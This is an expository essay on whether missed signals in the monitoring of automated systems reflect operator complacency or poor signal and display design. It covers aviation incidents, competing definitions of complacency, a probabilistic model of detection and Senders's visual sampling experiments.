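# Missed signals in the monitoring of automated systems: operator complacency or poor signal and display design

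## What it means to monitor an automated system, and what "complacency" has meant

In the study of people and machines, monitoring means looking at sources of information about a system over time to learn its state. Airline pilots monitor autopilots, plant operators monitor the controllers that run a chemical process, and air traffic controllers monitor a computer display of air traffic. When one of them misses a warning, investigators often attribute the miss to complacency. In its technical sense, complacency means monitoring an automated system less often than some stated optimum. In everyday use it also implies a self-satisfied attitude, and writers on accidents often do not say which sense they intend. The psychologist Neville Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a miss does not by itself show complacency, because detection (recognising that a signal is present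 and responding to it) depends on the signal and the display as well as on how often somebody looks.

### The supervisor's job

In a simple example, an automatic controller keeps the temperature of a tank of liquid between two marks on a gauge by adjusting the heater whenever the temperature drifts. An operator at the same panel keeps a log, runs two pumps by hand and answers the telephone. Her employer also expects her to notice if the controller stops working. It nearly always works, but once in a long while it fails to correct a drift and gives no alarm. This is an automation failure, which means that the automated system does not do what the operator relies on it to do. The signal is the gauge needle beyond its mark, and she has to act on it before the liquid overheats.

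Engineers call the operator a supervisory controller. Prinzel's NASA memorandum *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (2002) describes the same change of role in the cockpit, where pilots who once did the work by hand came to watch a machine do it and to step in only in emergencies. Prinzel traces the worry about this change to Sheridan and Farrell in 1974. The operator also has other duties, and every look at the gauge takes time from the pumps and the log, so it would be unreasonable to ask her to watch the gauge without a break.

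### From signal to response

For the needle's movement to be useful, the gauge has to show the true temperature. The operator then has to look at it while the needle is past the mark, tell a real excursion from the needle's ordinary jitter, judge that it is worth a response, and respond in time. A miss is a signal that was present but that the operator didn't respond to, or responded to too late to matter. It can result from a failure at any of these stages.

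A display can fail even when the operator does everything right. On 16 May 1976, the radar data processing at the Miami air traffic centre stopped for five minutes, and the indication that warned of a frozen display failed too. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) report in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* that the controllers' scopes went on showing an apparently normal picture. A controller who stared at one aircraft for long enough might have noticed that it had stopped moving, but the warning was meant to make that unnecessary. The remedy was a computer program with a much fuller set of fault messages.

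Failures to look often have a mundane cause. In December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 crashed near Miami while its crew worked on a landing-gear light and nobody monitored the altitude. *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, Gawron's (2019) review of research on complacency and awareness in aviation, gives the crash as an example of distraction by another task. In other cases, people look but the evidence is too poor. Mica Endsley, who studies how pilots keep track of their situation, reviewed a set of accidents from 1989 to 1992. In one of them, a runway collision in fog, she recorded that the information was difficult to detect for both the crew and the controller.

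An operator can also hear a loud, unmistakable warning and not take the action it calls for. In July 1976 an airline pilot approaching San Francisco found that the flaps would not extend past an early setting, and steepened the descent. The high sink rate set off the ground proximity warning, which instructs the crew to pull up. The pilot knew the cause and landed. In an account reprinted by Billings and colleagues, the pilot explains that the same command was used for a high sink rate, wrongly set flaps or landing gear, and rising ground, so crews had to guess what had triggered it, and that a few malfunctions were enough to make them doubt it. Had there been a hill ahead, the same reasoning would have led to a miss at the stage of judgement. The alert also drowned out the crew's calls of speed and height and all talk with the tower, which made it harder to respond to anything else.

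Jones and Endsley sorted the errors in 143 incidents reported to NASA between January 1986 and May 1992, and the categories that Gawron reproduces from their work follow much the same path. Some reporters had no data available, or had data that were hard to discriminate. Others failed to monitor, misperceived what they saw, or had a wrong idea of how the system worked. Failure to monitor was the most common problem, so insufficient monitoring is a real one. But the reasons for it give less support to the usual diagnosis of complacency, because the most frequent was distraction by another task, which Jones and Endsley counted separately from over-reliance on automation. People chose what to report, often about themselves, so the incidents are better evidence that each kind of error occurs than of how common it is.

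Two pilots in the same cockpit can go wrong at different stages. In a take-off crash with wrongly set flaps and slats (the surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed), Endsley attributed the first officer's error to a failure to monitor under a heavy task load. She attributed the captain's error to missing data, because an automatic system had failed. A similar accident happened at Detroit in August 1987, when a Northwest Airlines jet took off with its flaps and slats unset and 154 people died. Prinzel reports that the official investigators blamed the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist and named the take-off warning system, which was not working, as a contributing factor. He also attributes the accident partly to the crew's "complacent reliance" on automation. The crew cannot have missed the warning, because it never sounded, but they did omit a check that did not depend on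 it. Whether that omission counts as complacency depends on how the term is defined.

### What "complacency" has meant

Accident investigators used the word "complacency" before anyone had studied the phenomenon. The International Society of Air Safety Investigators' *Proceedings 1977* (1977) list a paper whose title begins "Complacency - It Kills". The definition that later researchers quote most dates from 1976 and describes complacency as "self-satisfaction" that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Prinzel attributes it to the coding manual for NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), by Charles Billings and four colleagues. Pilots, controllers and others send the ASRS confidential reports of things that went wrong, and its staff needed codes to sort these reports.

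That definition links an attitude, a mistaken belief and a lapse of watchfulness, but only loosely, with the word "may". It does not mention automation or specify how much watching would have been enough. The scheme's first quarterly report, which the same five people wrote, does not contain the definition. In its discussion of automation, Billings and colleagues connect the new human problems with warning and alerting functions and with coordination between people, and they do not mention self-satisfaction.

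Complacency is a loose code that can cover conditions as different as tiredness and self-satisfaction, which have different remedies. The aviation safety firm ARGUS compiled its *ASOS Research Brief Complacency* (2023) from 50 ASRS reports citing complacency. The most common reason was a familiar airport, with 18 reports, but one reporter blamed fatigue for leaving him slightly complacent and slow to react.

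In 1981 Earl Wiener, a researcher on human factors in aviation, presented a paper titled *Complacency: Is the Term Useful for Air Safety?* at a Flight Safety Foundation seminar. According to Prinzel, Wiener had considered how often the term appeared in ASRS reports and accident analyses. Frequent use does not show that people meant the same thing by the term or applied it correctly. A passage attributed to the paper in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, describes complacency as a result of experience, training and knowledge, and as a cause of rushed checklists, neglected instruments, shortcuts and poor judgment. It is hard to name an error that complacency, used this broadly, would not explain.

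By Prinzel's account, Wiener proposed that researchers start investigating complacency in order to develop effective countermeasures. Writers, including Prinzel, often credit him with defining it as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion", but Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, two psychologists who reviewed the field in 2010, treat the phrase as one that Wiener discussed. The phrase describes a state of mind, as the ASRS wording does, but not what a suspicious person would do differently.

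The industry continued to use "complacency" to mean an attitude. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Coping with High-tech Cockpit Complacency* (1992) warned crews that equipment that eased their workload could also reduce their attention and so contribute to complacency, and recommended cockpit teamwork as part of the answer. Psychologists meanwhile turned the idea into a trait. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman built a 20-item questionnaire to measure a person's potential for complacency, including a statement about whether cash machines save time compared with a bank teller. They derived its factors from the answers of 139 undergraduates. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) presents a newer scale based on the same principle. It defines complacency as "sub-optimal monitoring" of automation, and the potential for it as a tendency that a person carries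 from one situation to another, similar to trust but distinct from it.

It is uncertain how closely this sort of questionnaire tracks monitoring performance. In a study of 40 undergraduates that Gawron summarises, Prinzel and three colleagues found that people who scored high on the older scale did worse at monitoring an automated system, but also at a manual tracking task that involved no automation to be complacent about. Scores on the scale correlated at 0.71 with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs. Much of what the scale measures may therefore be general inattentiveness.

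Critics have challenged the term more directly. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online library of aviation safety, lists terms that authors have offered as equivalents, including overconfidence, contentment and loss of situation awareness. It sets out the charge that complacency is a folk model, which replaces one broad term with another without breaking it down into observable behaviour. Such explanations are hard to prove wrong and spread easily.

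Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and incidents involving track workers since 2005 and found that "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common classification, present in 75 per cent of them. Aerossurance, which reports the figure, cautions that it depends on how consistently people coded the events, and that the word may have served as a convenient label. In one near miss close to Doncaster in May 2015, a team walked back along a line still open to trains because they had done so that morning without trouble. All of them agreed afterwards that complacency was a factor. They were not monitoring a machine, and "complacency" here refers to a belief about risk that turned out badly.

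### A definition by rate, and what it leaves to settle

In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey tried to state what the competing definitions had in common. Their working definition has three parts. A person is monitoring an automated system, the person does so less often than some standard or optimal rate, and this has an observable effect on performance, usually a missed malfunction or a very late reaction to one. The definition drops the operator's attitude and keeps only behavior that an experimenter can count and a consequence that can be recorded. Most of the laboratory work on complacency makes sense only under this definition.

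The same review covers automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid's advice instead of looking for information oneself. A person may follow wrong advice, or do nothing because the aid gave no prompt. Complacency in Parasuraman and Manzey's sense concerns how often a person checks the machine, while automation bias concerns what the person decides based on its output.

The older definitions and the newer one can classify the same operator differently. Suppose the woman at the tank thinks the controller is infallible and is pleased with how well her shifts go, but checks the gauge exactly as often as the plant's procedures require. She has the self-satisfaction in the ASRS definition and the low index of suspicion, but she is not complacent by Parasuraman and Manzey's definition. Suppose instead that she distrusts the controller, but a troublesome pump keeps her from the gauge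 for much longer than the procedures allow, and she misses a drift. She then meets all three of their conditions, even though she is not self-satisfied.

Because the third condition requires an effect on performance, the definition oddly stops covering the operator if she neglects the gauge in the same way on a night when the controller works perfectly and no harm follows. This matters little to an experimenter, who decides when the automation fails and can record where people look. An investigator arrives after the tank has overheated, when only the effect on performance is known, and still has to find out how often the operator looked at the gauge and how often she should have.

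## Why a missed signal does not by itself show complacency

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki objected to calling an operator complacent merely because she missed a signal. Moray addressed the same question in two papers of his own, *Are Observers Ever Really Complacent When Monitoring Automated Systems?* (2000) and *Monitoring, Complacency, Scepticism and Eutactic Behaviour* (2003).

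Moray calls monitoring at the optimal sampling rate "eutactic". Sampling means taking separate looks at a source of information, and the optimal rate best balances the value of those looks against what is lost by neglecting other tasks. An operator who looks less often than that is complacent, and one who looks more often is sceptical.

### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises and a conclusion. Their wording and order here are a reconstruction. SKYbrary reports that "some argue" part of this reasoning, without naming anyone.

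1. An operator is complacent only if she monitors the automated system less often than the optimal rate.
2. The optimal rate leaves gaps between looks, because she has other work to do, and a signal can come and go in a gap.
3. When she does look, she may still fail to recognise the signal. Recognition depends on how the display presents the signal, how far it stands out from the noise (the random variation around it), and how much evidence she wants before she acts.
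4. An operator who monitors at the optimal rate can therefore miss a signal.
5. So the fact that an operator missed a signal does not show that she was complacent.

One possible case of a miss without complacency is enough to establish the conclusion, and the second and third premises each supply one. Critics are most likely to dispute the definition in the first premise, since most people use "complacent" to describe an attitude, not a rate. But the conclusion also holds if complacency is an attitude, because an anxious, suspicious operator can still miss a faint signal. The definition does affect what evidence an investigator would need next, since he could learn about an attitude by interviewing the operator but would need a record of where she looked to determine a rate.

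Under this conclusion, operators can still be complacent at times, and a miss can still be evidence of complacency. The strength of that evidence depends on how often careful operators miss the same signal. In the title of his own 2000 paper, Moray asks a much bolder question, whether observers are *ever* really complacent. It cannot be answered by logic alone, because the answer depends on how people actually look at automated systems.

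Researchers, like accident investigators, may have inferred complacency from a missed signal alone. According to Innes-Jones, in *Complacency as a Causal Factor in Accidents* (2012), most research on complacency concerns the monitoring of automated systems and treats a missed signal as complacent behaviour. If she is right, these experiments, like accident reports, don't establish complacency unless the experimenter also recorded how often the operator looked at the display and stated how often would have been optimal.

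### Two operators

An invented case illustrates the difference between monitoring and detection. Ruth watches an automatic controller that heats a tank, and she checks its gauge every ten minutes, which is the optimal rate. The gauge is old, and its needle trembles across a wide arc even when the temperature is steady. One night the controller fails, and the needle starts to tremble around a point slightly past the mark. Ruth checks on time, but she mistakes the reading for the usual trembling and goes back to her other work, and the tank overheats.

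Paul looks every forty minutes and reads a magazine in between. The needle on his gauge stays steady until his controller fails, then swings to the end of the scale. Paul happens to look up a few minutes later, sees the needle and turns off the heater.

Because Ruth missed her signal and Paul caught his, an employer who judged them by results would question Ruth about her attitude and thank Paul, although only Paul was complacent.

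If Ruth had worked with Paul's gauge, she would probably have caught the drift at her next look. She would have been eutactic and successful, and nobody would have investigated her. If Paul had worked with Ruth's gauge and missed the drift, he would have been complacent and unsuccessful, which is what people mean when they write "complacency" in an accident report. Even then, his complacency might not have caused the miss, because he might have missed the drift even if he had looked every ten minutes, as Ruth did. So an investigator who finds that an operator looked too seldom still has to ask whether looking more often would have made a difference. Parasuraman and Manzey's definition at least reflects this problem, because it requires the low rate of monitoring to have had an observable effect.

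### Detection as a product

The same reasoning can be written as a multiplication. For a particular fault in the machine,

P(detect) = P(displayed) × P(a look falls while it is displayed) × P(recognised and reported, given the look)

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. The fault is treated as "displayed" only while a response would still help, so recognising it too late counts as a miss.

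If any one of the three is zero, the operator cannot detect the fault. At Detroit in 1987 the take-off warning never sounded, so paying more attention to warnings could not have helped the crew. The L-1011 crew near Miami had an altitude display, but nobody was watching it. The pilot approaching San Francisco heard his warning and decided, with some reason, not to obey it.

Made-up numbers for Ruth and Paul show how the probabilities combine. Suppose the needle passes the mark eight minutes before the liquid overheats, and both gauges always show the drift, so the first probability is 1. If an operator looks at regular intervals and the controller can fail at any moment, the chance that a look falls within those eight minutes is eight divided by the interval in minutes. That gives 0.8 for a look every ten minutes and 0.2 for a look every forty. Suppose also that an operator who looks at the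 steady needle always recognises a drift, but one who looks at the trembling needle recognises it one time in four. For simplicity, the optimal rate is the same for both gauges, although a real calculation might give different ones.

| Interval between looks | Needle | Chance that a look falls in time | Chance of recognition at that look | Chance of detection | Complacent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
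| 10 minutes | Steady | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | No |
| 10 minutes | Trembling | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 | No |
| 40 minutes | Steady | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 40 minutes | Trembling | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | Yes |

Ruth, whose needle trembles, and Paul, whose needle is steady, have the same chance of detecting a failure, and each would miss about eighty in a hundred. An investigator who had only a list of their misses, however long, could not tell which of them was complacent.

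The investigator would want to tell the two cases apart because they need different remedies. A steady needle would raise Ruth's chance of detecting the signal from 0.20 to 0.80. Paul already has a steady needle, so he would have to look every ten minutes to reach 0.80.

An operator who checks a gauge that nobody could misread, and checks it at the optimal rate, still misses one failure in five. The optimal rate depends on how much harm an overheated tank would do and how important the pumps and the log are. If the tank could explode, the rate would be far higher. But as long as the operator has other work worth doing, the best rate may leave some failures undetected.

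### When more looking helps

SKYbrary makes a similar case against inferring complacency from a miss, but overstates it. It says that detectability is a function of the signal-to-noise ratio and the observer's response criterion (the amount of evidence an observer requires before reporting a signal), "not of sampling strategy". That is right for a single look. When Ruth looks at the gauge, her chance of recognising the drift depends on how clearly the needle shows it and how much evidence she requires, not on when she last looked. But an employer cares whether she detects the drift before the tank overheats, which depends heavily on how often she looks.

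If she looks more often, a look is more likely to fall within the eight minutes, and she may get several looks at the same drift. With a look every two minutes, she would get four. If each look gives her an independent one-in-four chance of recognising the drift, the probability that she misses it all four times is 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. Her chance of detection would be about 0.68, compared with 0.20 at one look every ten minutes. So an operator can partly make up for a poor display by looking more often.

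She would neglect the pumps as a result, and in Moray's terms she would now be sceptical. She would probably also raise more false alarms. If she mistakes ordinary trembling for a drift once in fifty looks, she would raise about one false alarm in an eight-hour shift when looking every ten minutes, and about five when looking every two minutes.

Extra looks help only if they bring new evidence. The needle trembles, so a second look may catch it in a position that shows the problem more clearly. But if the gauge always reads several degrees too low, every look gives the same wrong answer. The calculation also assumes that Ruth judges each reading afresh, when she may have decided at the first look that nothing was wrong.

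The signal can also affect whether anybody looks. If Paul's tank had a horn, the sound would bring him to the gauge even if he were absorbed in his magazine. An investigator could not count that look as monitoring, because the horn prompted it. Whether an operator looks therefore depends partly on the display's design, and a record of looks is most informative about the operator's monitoring when it covers the hours in which nothing called for attention.

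The chance of recognition also depends partly on the operator. Suppose Ruth is certain that her controller never fails. She looks every ten minutes, as she should, but only an enormous swing of the needle would persuade her that something was wrong. Most people would call her complacent, and her attitude would cause misses, but a definition based only on the rate of looking does not cover her. This is a weakness of the definition. Even so, a miss alone would not show that she was complacent, because the investigator would still need separate evidence of how she judged what she saw. Demanding strong evidence can also be reasonable, as it arguably was for the pilot at San Francisco.

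SKYbrary also goes too far in claiming that nobody can establish that an operator looked too seldom, because nobody can define the optimum. A few lines earlier, the same article calls the optimum "very difficult" to define, which is easier to defend. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to define it for a flight simulation in which people performed several tasks at once, one of them automated. The model scores how each person divides attention, so a researcher can compare what people did with the best they could have done.

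Applying the model to data from earlier experiments showed that people monitored less efficiently when their automation's reliability was constant and high. But their monitoring became more efficient over time. According to the paper, this improvement is inconsistent with the view that complacency caused their poor performance.

That conclusion is reasonable if complacency develops as people get used to a reliable machine. It is weaker if complacency means looking less often than the optimum, since someone who starts far below the optimum and improves may still be below it. A poor pattern of attention also does not necessarily mean too few looks at the automated task. Still, the model lets researchers discuss complacency in terms of what people looked at, which they cannot do with only a count of missed failures.

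### Whether complacency is a folk model

Complacency remains a usable idea in Moray's vocabulary, because an operator may turn out to have been complacent if somebody states the optimal pattern of looking and records where and when the operator looked. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) made a more sweeping criticism in *Human factors and folk models*. They used complacency about automation as their main example of a folk model, which is a label that merely replaces another label, is hard to disprove and gets applied to situations it was "never meant to speak about".

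The complaint about labels is easiest to see in the older definitions. If complacency means self-satisfaction, SKYbrary points out, looking for self-satisfaction in an air traffic controller's behaviour is no improvement on looking for complacency. The investigator still doesn't know what produces the self-satisfaction or how it leads the controller to miss things. Innes-Jones, summarising Dekker and Hollnagel, reports that they think complacency should not count as an objective cause. In her account, faulty perception, diverted attention, poor decisions and gathering too little information are narrower descriptions that explain more. These fit the product formula quite well, because diverted attention and too little information-gathering reduce the chance of a look, while faulty perception and poor decisions reduce the chance that a look leads to a report.

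The complaint that a charge of complacency can't be falsified applies to some uses of the word more than others. Suppose an investigator calls Ruth complacent, and she produces a video of herself looking at the gauge every ten minutes. If he replies that she must have looked complacently, only catching the drift could have cleared her, and his claim adds nothing to the fact that she missed it. A definition based on how often she looked avoids this problem, but only if somebody sets the optimal rate without reference to the outcome. An investigator who chooses that rate after the accident can always say that Ruth's was too low.

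Innes-Jones illustrates the third fault with a construction worker whom people may call complacent for going without a hard hat and gloves. She finds it hard to see what evidence supports this. The research concerned people watching automated systems, and a worker without a hat is not failing to sample anything. The track workers near Doncaster are a similar case.

Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism is therefore strongest against definitions based on attitude, and much weaker against Parasuraman and Manzey's rate-based definition, published six years later. Innes-Jones notes that even this definition applies only where the best behaviour is known and can be related to the system's performance. Few accident investigators can meet both conditions.

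Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers pay less attention to states of mind, which they can only infer, and more to the characteristics of performance. They linked this to measurement, because a model describes which parts of performance are essential and so determines what a researcher can measure. The product formula is a small model of this kind. Unlike the word "complacency", it specifies what an experimenter should record, namely when people look, how long the signal lasts, and how often people recognise it when they are looking straight at it.

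But a researcher who ignored states of mind altogether would miss differences that affect the remedy. Two operators might both check their gauges every forty minutes, one because he trusts the controller completely and the other because a faulty pump takes up all his time. They perform identically, but the first needs to know how often the controller fails and the second needs the pump repaired. To tell them apart, an investigator has to consider what each of them believed or how much work he had.

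In a 2008 reply to Dekker and Hollnagel's paper and an earlier one by Dekker and David Woods, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended three concepts of this sort: situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them), mental workload and trust in automation. Complacency is not one of the three. Parasuraman and colleagues pointed to a large body of experiments on each concept and argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiological readings and people's own reports, with help from computer models. They also argued that the concepts are distinct from performance and that evidence can prove claims about them wrong. They complained that their critics had caricatured their framework for designing automated systems as "abracadabra" and had made factual errors in describing it.

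Trust is the closest of the three to complacency, and evidence that researchers can measure trust helps explain why some people might look too seldom. But an operator can trust her controller completely and still look as often as she should. To defend complacency in the same way, researchers would need to measure how often people look and compare that with an optimum that does not depend on whether they caught the fault.

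Even if such a defence succeeded and complacency became as respectable a concept as mental workload, Moray and Inagaki's argument would be unaffected. A missed signal would still not be enough to show complacency, just as a headache is not enough to diagnose a fever, even though doctors can define and measure fever precisely.

### Blame and design

An investigator's label for a miss also affects what happens to the operator. Aerossurance quotes Moray and Inagaki as writing that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator". They considered such blame undesirable because the fault might lie in poor system design.

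The remark about blame is true of the everyday word "complacency", which, as Innes-Jones observes, often suggests wilful neglect, but it is less true of the technical sense. If a troublesome pump keeps an operator away from the gauge, she meets the definition based on rate, but it would be unfair to blame her. However, a reader of an accident report will probably take the word as an accusation whichever sense the investigator meant.

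Moray and Inagaki wrote that the so-called complacent *behaviour* might be the fault of design, and design can affect how often people look as well as what they see. If a plant puts the gauge at the far end of the room, the operator has to walk to it for every look and spends longer away from the pumps. The optimal rate of looking may then fall, so she could look rarely, miss the drift and still be eutactic. An investigator who compared her with an operator whose gauge was close by would wrongly conclude that she was complacent.

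Innes-Jones offers a reason investigators might overlook this. Most models of accidents, she writes, describe failure as a chain of causes and effects, with the operator as the last line of defence. The operator's inaction then looks like the final cause. She suggests that a negative word such as "complacency" may predispose investigators to blame an individual and focus too much on the accident's immediate cause. This is plausible, but she does not report an experiment in which investigators judged the same accident with and without the word.

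The label can also lead a company to the wrong remedy. *Misconceptions of human factors concepts* (2019) gives the example of a safety poster that urges employees to "overcome complacency". Such a poster treats complacency as a problem of motivation that encouragement can fix, whereas a human factors specialist would ask how a different task design could make unexpected changes less destructive. In Ruth's invented example, if a poster led her to look twice as often, every five minutes, her chance of detecting a drift on the trembling gauge would rise from 0.20 to about 0.36. A steady needle would raise it to 0.80 without taking any more of her time. The poster might work very well for Paul if he paid attention to it.

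Innes-Jones would rather drop the word "complacency" and ask how people perceive risk and how much they will tolerate. On her account, an operator with a very reliable machine may decide to monitor it less, weighing a lighter workload against the chance that the automation fails. An investigator can examine the reasons for that decision. If the operator has weighed these correctly, he is monitoring at the optimal rate and is not complacent. If he has underestimated the chance of failure, he will monitor too little, and better information might correct him.

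This is a more useful explanation than self-satisfaction of why an operator looks too seldom, but it does not make it any easier to establish that he did. An investigator who knows only that a signal was missed could say that the operator misjudged the risk as readily as that he was complacent, and in Ruth's case both explanations would be wrong. Aerossurance sees an advantage in a framework that covers more than the monitoring of automation and can also apply to whole organisations. That breadth may suit track workers walking along an open line, but it carries some of the danger of overgeneralising that Dekker and Hollnagel described.

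Research on near misses suggests that an operator's successes deserve attention too. Innes-Jones cites a 2008 study by Dillon and Tinsley, which found that managers who had experienced a near miss tended to see less risk in a hazard and make riskier decisions than managers who had not. Paul's lucky look at the gauge was a near miss, and he may well conclude from it that checking it once every forty minutes is often enough.

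## How often an operator should look

To judge whether an operator looked at a gauge too seldom, an investigator needs a figure for how often she should have looked. The best-known way to calculate one comes from John Senders, a psychologist who began in the 1950s to study how people watch instruments. Under his rule, the faster an instrument's reading changes, the more often the operator should look at it. The rule works well for following a moving needle, but it leaves out information needed to decide how often to check a machine that hardly ever fails.

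### One pair of eyes

People see fine detail only in the centre of their field of vision, so an operator with several dials has to look at them in turn. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, treated the observer as a single channel that deals with one source of information at a time while the others queue. If a second source needs attention while she is reading the first, she may miss what happens there. They argued that with only one source and no distractions, she would detect nearly everything.

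One theory is that growing uncertainty about a gauge's reading makes operators look at it again. Once an operator looks away, the needle may move, and she gradually forgets what it read, so she eventually needs to check even a steady gauge again.

The length of each look matters too. *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control* (Moray, 1980) reports the eye movements of radar operators, sampled once a second. An operator looking at an information board had a 0.69 chance of still looking at it a second later, compared with 0.40 for a fighter aircraft on the display. If those chances stay constant, a typical look at the board lasted about three seconds and a look at the fighter less than two. Moray thought the looks at the board were longer because it probably held a lot of information and was hard to read. A board that is hard to read can therefore cause an operator to miss a signal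 on a clear display beside it, because it keeps the operator's eyes away from that display.

### Two looks per cycle

Senders took his rule from Claude Shannon's work on communication. A source's bandwidth, W, is the frequency of the fastest component of its movement, in hertz (cycles per second). Under the rule, an observer has to look at the source 2W times a second to reconstruct its movement.

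Suppose a needle swings up and down once every 20 seconds (0.05 Hz), and an operator looks at it every 15 seconds, starting when it is at the top. She sees it at the top, in the middle, at the bottom, in the middle and at the top again. A needle that swung once a minute would give her the same readings, so she cannot tell the two apart.

If an operator looks s times a second at a gauge whose needle moves in a wave of frequency f, her readings also fit a wave of frequency s − f (ignoring any minus sign). When s is less than 2f, this second wave is slower than the real one, and she can't tell from the readings which is real. A real gauge's movement is a mixture of waves, the fastest of which has frequency W. If she looks more than 2W times a second, every alternative wave is faster than W, and she can rule it out because she knows the gauge never moves that fast. At exactly 2W, she could catch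 the needle in the middle of its swing every time, but in practice people ignore this borderline case.

The rule assumes that the operator reads only the needle's position. If she can also judge its speed, W looks a second are enough. Reconstruction also uses later readings to fill in earlier gaps, whereas an operator needs to know straight away whether something is wrong. Senders and colleagues recognised that most operators only check whether a value has gone outside its limits, which the paper calls "check-reading", and do not reconstruct the signal. They argued that the rate of looking should still be proportional to bandwidth if all the signals vary by the same amount and have equally distant limits.

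A designer can also use the rule to estimate workload before building a panel. Senders and colleagues put an average look at 0.4 seconds, including the time to move the eyes, or 2.5 looks a second. Dials whose bandwidths add up to 1.25 Hz would therefore fully occupy an observer.

### Watching dials in the laboratory

In Senders's first experiment, five undergraduates watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. The dials had bandwidths from 0.08 to 0.64 Hz. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) gives the best-fitting line as 0.05 + 2.44W looks per second, where W is a dial's bandwidth in Hz, with a correlation of 0.98. The slope is somewhat steeper than the predicted 2.

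The 1966 experiments used six dials whose bandwidths totalled 1.20 Hz, close to a full load. Five high-school students practised for ten hours, and then a camera filmed their eyes at 12 frames a second. Equipment faults spoiled the comparison for two of them, so the main results of the first experiment come from the other three. The film could not show when a student looked at the same dial twice in a row, so Senders and colleagues corrected for this.

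| Bandwidth (Hz) | Looks per second under the 2W rule | Looks per second on film | Looks per second after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.82 |

The students looked at the slowest dials far more often than the rule required, and at the fastest ones less often. The corrected figures have a slope of 1.34. Eisma and colleagues give an uncorrected slope of only 0.61 and a correlation of 0.99 for four six-dial experiments combined. The high correlation means that looking increased almost linearly with bandwidth, but not that people looked at the rate the rule predicts.

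Senders and colleagues suggested that the students forgot the slow dials' readings and checked them again. They also suspected that the signals, made by adding regular waves together, were too predictable. When they switched to random noise, the two students whose films they analysed came closer to the rule. These students also looked away from the dials only about 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent in the other experiments.

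Because of one of the equipment faults, a student's fastest dial received no signal while the camera was running. She looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 times in the second and not at all in the tenth. This was sensible and consistent with the rule, since a needle that never moves has no bandwidth. But a needle may also stop moving because the instrument has broken, as the radar picture did at Miami in 1976. An operator who watches each gauge according to how much it moves will gradually stop watching one that has stuck.

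The rule may also apply least well to the people investigators most often call complacent, supervisors of reliable automated plants, who spend most of their time working well below capacity. Senders and colleagues meant their theory for an operator working at full capacity. Moray reports that beginners may simply go round the dials clockwise, and that Hamilton failed to find the expected pattern in a similar task. Hamilton suggested that the pattern appears only when people are working near their limit.

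### The Delft replication

Eisma and colleagues at Delft University of Technology were the first to properly repeat Senders's six-dial work. They showed 86 students seven 90-second videos of six moving dials, using the same bandwidths as in 1966. The students pressed the spacebar whenever a pointer crossed a marked threshold, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze 2,000 times a second. Averaged over time, their gaze closely matched Senders's results, with slopes between 0.61 and 0.68 from the first video to the last. They had practised for only 20 seconds on a single dial, although Senders had thought people needed long training to learn the bandwidths.

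The students seem to have needed so little practice because they responded to what the pointers were doing at the time. They were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away. They also responded to speed, looking at a normally slow pointer about as much as a normally fast one when it moved quickly. Eisma and colleagues concluded that people sample conditionally, depending on the state of the dials, rather than at fixed intervals. Senders and colleagues had proposed models of this kind in 1966, in which an observer returns sooner to a pointer that she last saw near its limit, but they couldn't test the models without a record of the pointer's position alongside the eye movements.

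The position of the dials also affected how often the students looked at them. The slope was 1.00 when the two fastest dials were in the middle and 0.44 in the layout that required the most eye movement. The students looked at the fastest dial 0.55 times a second in the first layout and 0.43 times a second in the second. The slope did not fall steadily across the layouts in between, but the difference between these two is experimental evidence that design can affect how often people look.

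Eisma and colleagues think the students noticed movement at the edge of their vision and then looked straight at it. In a pilot test with larger dials, one person managed the task while looking only at the centre of the screen. Eye-tracking data may therefore leave out part of what a person was monitoring.

Looking often did not guarantee that the students would detect a crossing. They caught only about half of the crossings, and 31 per cent on the slowest dial, even though people look at slow dials more often than the rule requires. The test was strict, since a press counted only if it came within half a second of the crossing, and some dials were much harder than others.

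### A fault that lasts three seconds

Suppose a pressure gauge has a bandwidth of 0.05 Hz. The rule requires 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 looks a second, or one look every ten seconds. The gauge also has a small flag that appears for three seconds when the automatic controller fails. Suppose also that an operator follows the rule exactly, the flag appears at a random moment, and each look takes negligible time.

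The flag appears for three seconds and the operator looks once every ten seconds, so she sees it in 30 per cent of cases. She misses it in the other 70 per cent, even though she follows the rule fully and would recognise the flag instantly if she saw it.

The rule fits the normal movement of the needle, which takes at least 20 seconds to complete a cycle, but a three-second flag is much faster. If the operator treated the flag as part of the signal, the bandwidth would be much higher. To be sure of catching the flag, she would have to look at least every three seconds, more than three times as often as under the rule, all day, for an event that might happen once a year.

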